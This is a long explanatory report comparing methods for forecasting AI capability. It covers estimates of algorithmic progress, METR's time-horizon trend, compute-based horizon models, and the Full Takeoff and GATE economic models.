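Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting recent capability gains. On three of its four measures, the best fit gave reasoning models a separate trend, with a one-off jump in performance followed by gains two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers also scaled up post-training and inference compute in the same few months that reasoning models arrived, so the causes of the gains can't be separated in the data. A rate fitted across 2023 to 2025 spreads the jump over those years, and extending that rate forward assumes that more jumps of that size will follow.

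Newer benchmarks probably raise the estimate as well. Developers train for the tests their customers care about, questions leak into training data, and older models had little training on tasks that now make up much of the index.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, his term for how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that nobody has reached. A forecast of transformative AI needs the frontier rate because no existing model has reached that level of capability.

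Frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves a counterfactual. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses the progress between two models as growth in effective compute. Measuring that growth directly would require training an enormous model with the old methods. Researchers instead train small models of different sizes with those methods and extrapolate, but the extrapolation may fail at large scale.

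Catch-up should be faster because competitors already know that the capability is achievable, and sometimes how to achieve it. Developers can also use an existing strong model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to copy its outputs, which is called distillation. The smaller model's training compute then leaves out the compute spent on the stronger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main analysis for this reason, though including them changed its results little, and developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. Scher kept them because developers will go on using old models to train new ones.

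The first model to reach a capability level can also use more compute than it needs. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to score 45 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also used a great deal of compute, accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x. The critic accepted that the two models explained less than he had thought.

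However, if each extra order of magnitude of compute improves frontier performance less than the last, old methods would need a vast amount of compute to match a new algorithm. The frontier rate, measured by that compute, would then be high. Scher was unsure how steeply returns diminish on practical tasks.

The frontier rate is therefore uncertain, but I would not put Scher's figures into its place.

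They describe how soon others can repeat an achievement, so using them to forecast a target nobody has reached will usually give too early a date.

The opposite mistake matters when estimating who else can build a dangerous model. Suppose a leading developer trains such a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a smaller group can use only 10²⁴. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, the group waits about 4.2 years for it to close the gap. At Scher's median of 16x a year, the wait is about 1.7 years.

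### Training efficiency and falling prices

A third kind of rate is how quickly the price falls for a fixed level of performance bought from an AI company. This price is easy to track. Genewein and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that it fell 5x to 10x a year, and Emberson and Roodman (2026) of Epoch AI, who found an average of 13x a year across reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks.

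These figures measure the cost of running models, while a compute-based forecast needs the cost of training them. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies find better ways to serve many users at once, and when competition cuts profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove some of these effects by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, and by dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3x a year. On that estimate, algorithms account for roughly half to two-thirds of the price decline, measured in logarithms.

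A forecaster who enters 13x a year as the rate of algorithmic progress counts some hardware improvement twice, because the compute projection already includes cheaper chips. If chips improve 1.35x a year, dividing that out leaves 9.6x, which still includes savings from serving and competition.

The table applies each rate to the worked example, with a gap of six orders of magnitude and training compute growing 4x a year.

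| Rate entered for algorithms | What the rate measures | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Training compute for image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 6.0 |
| 3x | Pre-training compute for language models (Ho and colleagues) | 5.6 |
| 6x | Training compute on a combined capability scale (*Rosetta Stone*) | 4.3 |
| 13x | Price of running models (Emberson and Roodman) | 3.5 |
| 16x | Catch-up training compute, median (Scher) | 3.3 |
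| 57x | Catch-up training compute, weighted average (Scher) | 2.5 |

The rates in the last three rows measure the wrong quantity for this forecast, and using them shortens it by two to three years. The 3x and 6x rows are closer to the right quantity, and the 1.3 years between their results is a better measure of the uncertainty, though the true frontier rate could be below 3x or above 6x.

### Turning the evidence into a parameter

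Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, first published in 2023, shows how much judgement goes into the step from a measured rate to a forecast. Like Cotra's model, it compares effective compute with a requirement, which it derives from scaling laws. Three parameters set the path of algorithms:

- a baseline rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775, which is the image-recognition estimate of Erdil and Besiroglu;
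- a "domain transfer multiplier" for how much faster or slower progress will be in models that could transform the economy, which comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff;
- a ceiling on the total improvement possible after 2023, which also comes from a staff poll.

The model multiplies the baseline by the multiplier to get a yearly rate r, and then applies the ceiling L:

A(t) = L × (1 − exp(−10^(r(t − 2022)) ÷ L)).

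The formula gives ordinary exponential growth while the accumulated improvement is far below L, and growth slows towards zero as the improvement nears L. The model runs many simulations, each with newly drawn parameter values. The probability for a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by that year.

Epoch AI's published settings give the multiplier a median of about 0.66, so its staff expected slower progress than in image recognition. Multiplying 0.66 by the baseline of 0.4 gives 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.8x, well below the 3x that Ho and colleagues later measured for language models. Matching that rate would have required a multiplier of about 1.2, near the top of the poll's range.

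Epoch AI also changed the baseline. It originally came from another staff poll, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.75. Epoch AI replaced the poll with the image-recognition data in July 2023 and revised the interval that October. The simulation settings in the appendix still use a mean of 0.55, which matches the older poll and would give about 2.3x a year. The baseline is the only input based on measured data, and opinion then changes it by a third.

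The model's ceiling on algorithmic progress has a median of about five orders of magnitude. At 1.8x a year, algorithms would not reach it until the early 2040s, so it hardly affects the model's median date of 2029. At 60x a year, they would reach it in three years, and the forecast would then depend mostly on the ceiling, which is a staff guess. Raising the rate in a model like this therefore requires reconsidering the ceiling.

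Genewein and colleagues handled the uncertainty by choosing low estimates. They multiplied yearly growth of 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then rounded down to 10x. Using 6x for algorithms would have doubled the yearly figure, making effective compute about a thousand times larger after the ten years they consider.

### What the measured rate already contains

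A measured rate of algorithmic progress reflects a period in which developers put more into research each year, using more compute for experiments, hiring more researchers, and improving their training data. It counts all of the resulting compute savings as algorithmic progress, including those from cleaner text and from data generated by other models.

From 2012 to 2023 these inputs grew enormously, yet algorithmic progress stayed fairly steady at around 3x a year. If ideas are getting harder to find, as growth economists assume in their ideas production functions, progress would have slowed had research effort stayed constant. Forecasting continued progress of 3x a year therefore assumes that research effort keeps rising. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption explicit for experiment compute in their model.

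AI systems have recently become another research input. The best evidence on their contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

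The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes were more important in late 2025.

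METR measured capability growth per year, so its result has to be converted before a compute-based model can use it. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the earlier pace came from compute growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x, then effective compute was growing by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. Progress 1.9 times as fast requires 2.05 orders of magnitude a year. If compute still contributes 0.60, algorithms have to contribute the other 1.45, which is about 28x a year. That triples the algorithmic growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, because algorithms account for all of the acceleration.

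That figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmark scores put the speed-up anywhere between 1.1x and 2.9x, and that adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x. At 1.4x, the same conversion gives about 8x a year. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gains. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying it needed to protect information that could help competitors.

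Some of the other evidence for AI's contribution is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this estimate little weight. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure and argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

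Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains why output might rise much more than progress. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Faster execution helps less if researchers are short of good ideas or compute to test them.

METR's 80% estimate also faces a challenge over experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses a model in which

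software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and research compute accounts for 45% of the gain in logarithms. Allowing for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Part of the dispute is about bookkeeping, since better AI may have been the reason for buying the extra compute. It still matters to a forecaster, because if the extra compute stops arriving, that part of the acceleration stops too.

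The attribution also matters for choosing the starting rate in a model that separately calculates how much AI speeds up research. Starting such a model at 28x a year would count AI's help twice. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 3x to 28x, measured on a log scale, the rate without its help is about 4.7x a year. If it supplied half, the rate is about 9x. Using rates from 2012 to 2023 avoids the double counting, since AI gave researchers little help then, but misses whatever else has sped up progress since.

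A forecaster who simply extends the recent rate instead assumes that AI's contribution stays at its October 2026 level, neither growing as models improve nor shrinking as ideas run out, a possibility that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* left out. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Even the shortest wait in the worked example, 2.5 years, extends well past that period.

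## Extrapolating capability against time or against inputs

To predict when AI will reach a milestone from growth rates in compute and algorithms, a forecaster must link those inputs to what AI systems can do. One approach skips this link and extrapolates a measured trend in capability over time. Another models capability as a function of compute and algorithms, so predicted progress slows when growth in those inputs slows. The two approaches can fit past data equally well and still give dates that are years apart.

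### METR's trend in time horizons

METR measures capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

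Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

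A forecast from this trend needs only a starting point Y₀ and a doubling time d:

Y(t) = Y₀ × 2^(t ÷ d).

Getting from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, which reaches 160 hours around August 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling and around May 2028 at seven months. The 3.6-month rate is growth of about 10x a year and the seven-month rate is a little over 3x, so the gap between the two forecasts widens quickly for longer tasks.

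The measured rate depends on the years and tasks included. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend after expanding its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubling the number that take people eight hours or more.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

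Changing the tasks shortened METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the GPT-5 estimate rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The long-run doubling time didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and METR estimated the rest, so the trend is least certain at long task lengths, where forecasters most want to extend it.

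The horizon may not apply fully to ordinary research work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, making the horizon depend on compute doesn't help, because the forecast would still be about the wrong quantity.

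### Replacing the calendar with compute

In a calendar trend, time stands in for everything developers did over the period, including buying more chips, hiring more researchers and finding better methods. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that METR's simple extrapolation therefore leaves out changes in the growth of compute or staff, AI's own help with research, and the possibility that doublings get easier or harder as tasks get longer.

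Whitfill and colleagues dealt with the compute part in November 2025. Their model uses four quantities:

- Y, the time horizon at 50% reliability;
- C, training compute;
- E, experiment compute;
- A, software efficiency.

They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

F can be any smooth function at this stage. Let g stand for a yearly growth rate in logarithms, as before, and let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Then

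g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A)).

Growth in the horizon is the growth in effective compute, scaled by γ.

The model then needs a rule for how algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues use the ideas production function of growth economics, with experiment compute as the only research input:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ sets how much extra experiment compute helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

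g(A) ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β.

If experiment compute stays constant, each improvement in A raises the denominator and slows further progress. Steady growth requires E^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means λ × g(E) = β × g(A). Rearranging gives

g(A) = (λ ÷ β) × g(E).

Algorithmic progress settles at this rate. If it starts too fast, A^β grows faster than E^λ and progress slows, and if it starts too slow, the reverse happens. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that while compute grows as quickly as it has recently, half of any gap between the actual rate and this one closes within months.

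The last step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the company's research and development (R&D) compute, R = C + E. All three then grow at the same rate, and substituting gives the main result:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g(R).

If γ is constant, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not have happened in this model if γ had been changing. A constant γ makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ.

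They estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those numbers, a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold, and the constant in the main result is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89.

If R&D compute grows 4x a year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.39, so the horizon's is 1.23. The horizon then grows about 3.4x a year and doubles every 6.8 months. If compute grows only 2x a year, the horizon's logarithmic growth rate halves to 0.61, and the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

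The first of these doubling times is close to METR's original seven months, although the inputs come from separate estimates. This gives some reassurance about the sizes of the parameters, but it doesn't show that the second figure is right, since the long-run record contains no period in which compute growth halved.

### A test with models of different sizes

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant with families of models that share algorithms but differ in compute. If F is a power law, log horizon should be linear in log training compute within each family, with the same slope in every family, even if one family has better algorithms than another.

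They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Llama models' horizons came directly from METR's task suite, though the measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones. For Qwen, they inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They fitted the resulting 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark.

After accounting for those starting levels, the shared slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on lines of the same slope. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained its 8, 70 and 405 billion-parameter Llama models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that a well-balanced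 training run would need to reach each model's prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949.

A curve whose slope falls as compute rises fits slightly better still, at 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because they come from only two families and show some sign of diminishing returns.

The bigger limitation is that the test covers only half of the model. Comparing a small Llama with a large one shows the effect of extra training compute when algorithms stay fixed, but not whether algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments. That slower algorithmic progress accounts for nearly half of the slowdown the model predicts.

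The same equations also give an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing growth in the horizon by γ gives growth in effective compute, and subtracting growth in training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. The estimate is about 3.5x a year, close to the 3x that Ho and colleagues measured for pre-training, although it also includes improvements in post-training. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x, so the agreement between the two figures is only weak support for the estimate.

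### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

To forecast, Whitfill and colleagues didn't need to know γ, β or λ separately. They estimated the whole constant from OpenAI's past:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

They reconstructed OpenAI's spending on R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted the dollars to FLOP. The horizon and compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so the ratio of their growth rates was close to one.

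For the future, they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and kept growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past pace. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Assumed returns to compute | Delay compared with the simple trend |
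|---|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% reliability | Constant | 2 years |
| One-week horizon, 50% reliability | Diminishing | 7 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% reliability | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon, 80% reliability | Constant | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because each remaining doubling takes longer once the slowdown begins. In the earlier example, halving compute growth adds 6.8 months to each doubling. A milestone four doublings away when growth slows arrives about two years late, and one ten doublings away more than five and a half years late. Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than those at 50%, so they need more doublings to reach the same milestone.

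Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further, because each doubling of the horizon then needs more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main results as a minimum if returns diminish and a maximum if they increase.

The delays also depend heavily on how fast the horizon grows before the slowdown. At the 3.6-month doubling time, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay it. The four-year delay in the forecast came from combining a slowdown around 2028 with a starting rate slower than METR later measured. A slowdown could still delay longer tasks by years.

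### The assumption that rules out a software intelligence explosion

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their ideas production function, so algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and the current state of algorithms. In their model, a company that replaced its researchers with a million excellent AI systems would progress no faster unless it also had more compute for experiments. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without more hardware. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and say that their model holds only until such an explosion begins, if one does. They made the assumption because they found a compute bottleneck plausible and because it keeps the relation between the horizon and compute simple.

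Another version of the model includes human researchers. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing algorithmic progress and compute the other third, and uses an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small partly because staff grows much more slowly than compute. If AI systems do research work and their effective numbers multiply each year, labour contributes far more and the slowdown shrinks. Calculating the size of this effect requires a model in which capability feeds back into research.

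Recent evidence fits poorly with the compute-only version. Because OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the past, the model can explain horizons growing 10x a year only if R&D compute also grows about 10x a year. OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4x a year through 2025, and METR did not attribute Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in training compute.

One explanation for the faster growth in horizons would leave the long-run relationship intact. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, suggested that horizons had sped up because companies began in 2024 to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase this compute very quickly from a small base, but only until it made up most of their training compute,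 and Kokotajlo expected growth in horizons to fall back towards its long-run average around then. METR's doubling time was still only 3.6 months almost a year later, so either the shift was taking longer than he expected or something else was also speeding up growth.

AI's help with research is the other main candidate. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic got roughly a twofold speed-up from additional labour without running into a compute bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck claims he has seen economists endorse, and that Whitfill and colleagues make an assumption at least as strong. He still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later, since some algorithms may work only at scales a company couldn't reach without more compute.

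The argument depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI labour. In Tadepalli's competing estimate, more of it came from growth in experiment compute, which would bring the evidence closer to what Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

### The case for the plain time trend

A time trend doesn't require figures that companies keep secret, whereas Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. It also fits the data well. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date. METR had seen no sign of growth slowing, so it didn't adopt an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit a ceiling,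 but there may still be one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines benchmarks into a broader scale of capability, built without using dates or compute. The best models have also improved steadily on this scale, by about 0.55 points a year. Scores on it predict the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and the yearly gain corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls this a naive forecast because it ignores what drives the trend.

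The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already. METR has traced the time-horizon trend back to 2019, so the rule supports extrapolating it for several more years but not several decades.

In the comments on that post, the argument for a plain time trend was an analogy to semiconductors. Chips improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, through many changes in design, materials and manufacturing. Extending that trend would have produced good forecasts without a theory of research spending or a projection of factory output. AI capability might behave the same way, and a model that ties progress to compute could add error by relying on an unreliable compute forecast.

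A reply cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared two general laws of technological progress across 62 technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time. Wright's law makes it fall with experience, measured by x, the total number of units that producers have made so far. For constants B, m and w, the two laws are

- Moore: cost = B × e^(−m × t);
- Wright: cost = B × x^(−w).

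Extrapolating the horizon against time treats progress as a function of time, as Moore's law does. The model of Whitfill and colleagues is closer to Wright's law, because progress depends on an input and is steady only while that input grows steadily. The main difference is that their input is the compute in use each year, while Wright's was cumulative production.

The two laws are hard to tell apart for a simple reason. If total production itself grows exponentially, at a rate p, then x is proportional to e^(p × t), and Wright's law becomes

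cost ∝ e^(−w × p × t).

When total output grows exponentially, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = w × p, where m is the rate at which costs fall over time, w is the exponent in Wright's law and p is the growth rate of output. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time total output doubles, and output doubles every two years. Both laws then give a 20% fall every two years, so data from that period cannot distinguish them. If output later takes four years to double, Moore's law still predicts a 20% fall every two years, while Wright's law predicts a 20% fall every four years.

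Chip makers greatly increased production over the decades in which chips improved steadily. The semiconductor record therefore fits both a law based on production and one based on time, and it is weak evidence that progress would have continued if the industry had stopped growing. Comparing many technologies helps distinguish the two laws only to the extent that production of some of them grew unevenly.

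### Why the past record can't settle it

AI has the same problem with more inputs. Between 2019 and 2025, spending, training compute, experiment compute and research staff all grew roughly exponentially, and so did the horizon. Suppose that growth in the horizon comes partly from compute and partly from anything else that arrives with time, such as ideas from universities:

g(Y) = a + c × g(R).

If R grew at a constant rate, past data give only one equation for two unknowns, a and c. In the example above, g(Y) = 1.23 and g(R) = 1.39. Those numbers fit a = 1.23 with c = 0, a = 0 with c = 0.89, or any weighted average of the two. Spending or staff would fit just as well as compute, with a different value of c.

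Departures from the steady trends could in principle separate these cases. If compute jumped one year and the horizon followed, that would be evidence for a link. But the data points are few and noisy. METR's January update covered only 14 models, of which 11 set a record. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. A compute series built partly on guesses adds more noise, and the time it takes for new chips to lead to better algorithms and then to a released model is unknown.

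The comparison of Llama and Qwen models avoids part of the problem, because it varies compute without any time passing. It gives good reason to expect that slower growth in training compute would slow the horizon's growth, but it is unclear whether algorithmic progress would slow as well. The next table shows the possibilities, using the same parameters as before. In its last column, companies stop increasing their spending on compute, so compute grows only because chips deliver about 1.35x more of it per dollar each year.

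| Assumption | Doubling time if compute grows 4x a year | If it grows 2x | If it grows 1.35x |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon follows the calendar | 6.8 months | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| Training compute matters, but algorithms improve on schedule | 6.8 months | 9.1 months | 11 months |
| Training compute matters, and algorithms depend on experiment compute | 6.8 months | 13.6 months | 31 months |

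All three rows fit the same past trend, so choosing between them requires other evidence. The test on model families counts against the top row, at least for a slowdown in training compute. The evidence that AI labour has sped up research at Anthropic counts against the bottom row, since labour may partly make up for missing experiments. That evidence doesn't show that the middle row is right, because AI's contribution may depend on having enough compute to run the AI researchers.

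Measuring how much algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute would require a case in which that compute grew at an unusual rate. A single company whose compute stalled would be a poor test, because it could keep improving by copying methods published by competitors with more compute. An industry-wide slowdown would be more informative, but the forecast is supposed to anticipate it. A developer could learn something sooner by giving similar research teams different amounts of experiment compute and comparing their algorithmic gains.

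## Models that calculate investment and research progress themselves

Whitfill and colleagues calculated algorithmic progress but took the future growth of compute from OpenAI's spending plans. Those plans depend on how useful AI becomes. More capable AI can do more of the research, and it also earns more money, which pays for more chips. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) therefore calculate both investment and research progress, though they treat investment differently.

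### The Full Takeoff Model

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so the starting point is AI that could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. A task counts once AI can do it, companies could profitably adopt AI for it within a year, and there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed, even if no company has adopted it yet.

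Takeoff time is then the gap in effective training compute between AI that can do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them, divided by how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was 10³² FLOP for a fifth of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, using 2020 algorithms, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence for this figure was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two such steps, or five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggested about two orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

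To find the speed, the model repeats four steps:

1. Multiply spending on the largest training run by FLOP per dollar and by software efficiency, which gives effective compute.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform.
3. Calculate how much the economy, hardware research and software research produce, given the people, machines and AI systems at work in each.
4. Use those results to set the next period's spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency.

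AI speeds up its own development in step 3. Suppose it takes over a fraction x of research tasks. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as much labour. If AI does just enough on its own tasks to keep pace, research output rises by that factor. If AI does far more, output rises further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for how strong this limit is, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³.

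| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The full model adds a further limit by assuming that a fixed share of tasks needs machinery that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour with no extra machinery would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. For software research, the model uses experiment compute in place of machinery.

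### Wake-up and the model's results

In the model, investment grows faster once AI can automate 6% of tasks, a threshold Davidson called "wake-up", because investors then recognise how much AI could be worth. After wake-up, inputs to hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour going into software research grows 25% instead of 20%. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and worldwide spending on those chips doubles about every three years.

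Davidson based these rates on the growth of the chip industry, the time it takes to build a chip factory, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. He called the investment assumptions "hacky", because the model doesn't represent what investors stand to gain. As with Cotra's rates, a forecaster sets them, but the date they take effect depends on the rest of the model.

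In the best-guess run, which uses Davidson's preferred value for every input, AI becomes able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2044 after a takeoff of about five years. Without AI's help with research and the wider economy, the takeoff would last about 12 years. Cotra's method gives 2050 for the same compute requirement, though her milestone, transformative AI, is somewhat less demanding. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI speeding up progress before it can automate all cognitive tasks and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes partly offset these effects.

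Other results come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 such runs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the same website gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. The text of Davidson's report gives 2043 and 2.9 years, apparently from a different version of the analysis.

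The median takeoff is shorter than in the best-guess run for two reasons. Low compute requirements rule out a wide gap, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some runs also make research tasks easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up research when takeoff begins. In Davidson's report, 80% of the takeoffs last between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date and the median takeoff are separate statistics, so pairing them doesn't describe any single run.

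If full automation always requires 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap means that AI can do a fifth of tasks with less compute. AI then starts helping with research earlier, so full automation arrives sooner, but takeoff lasts longer. A forecaster who widens the gap to be more cautious about takeoff therefore also brings forward the date of full automation.

### GATE and its planner

In the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), an imaginary decision-maker called a social planner chooses investment for the whole world, with no wake-up threshold (*GATE*, 2025). The planner tries to maximize people's long-run consumption and values next year's consumption about 5% less than this year's. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it.

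Three modules connect these choices. The AI development module calculates effective compute from spending. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that are automated and the number of "digital workers" that perform them. The macroeconomic module calculates output from human workers, digital workers and capital, and part of that output funds the next round of investment.

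For software efficiency S, the development module uses the same kind of ideas production function as Whitfill and colleagues, with yearly research spending I as the input:

g(S) = θ × I^λ ÷ S^φ,

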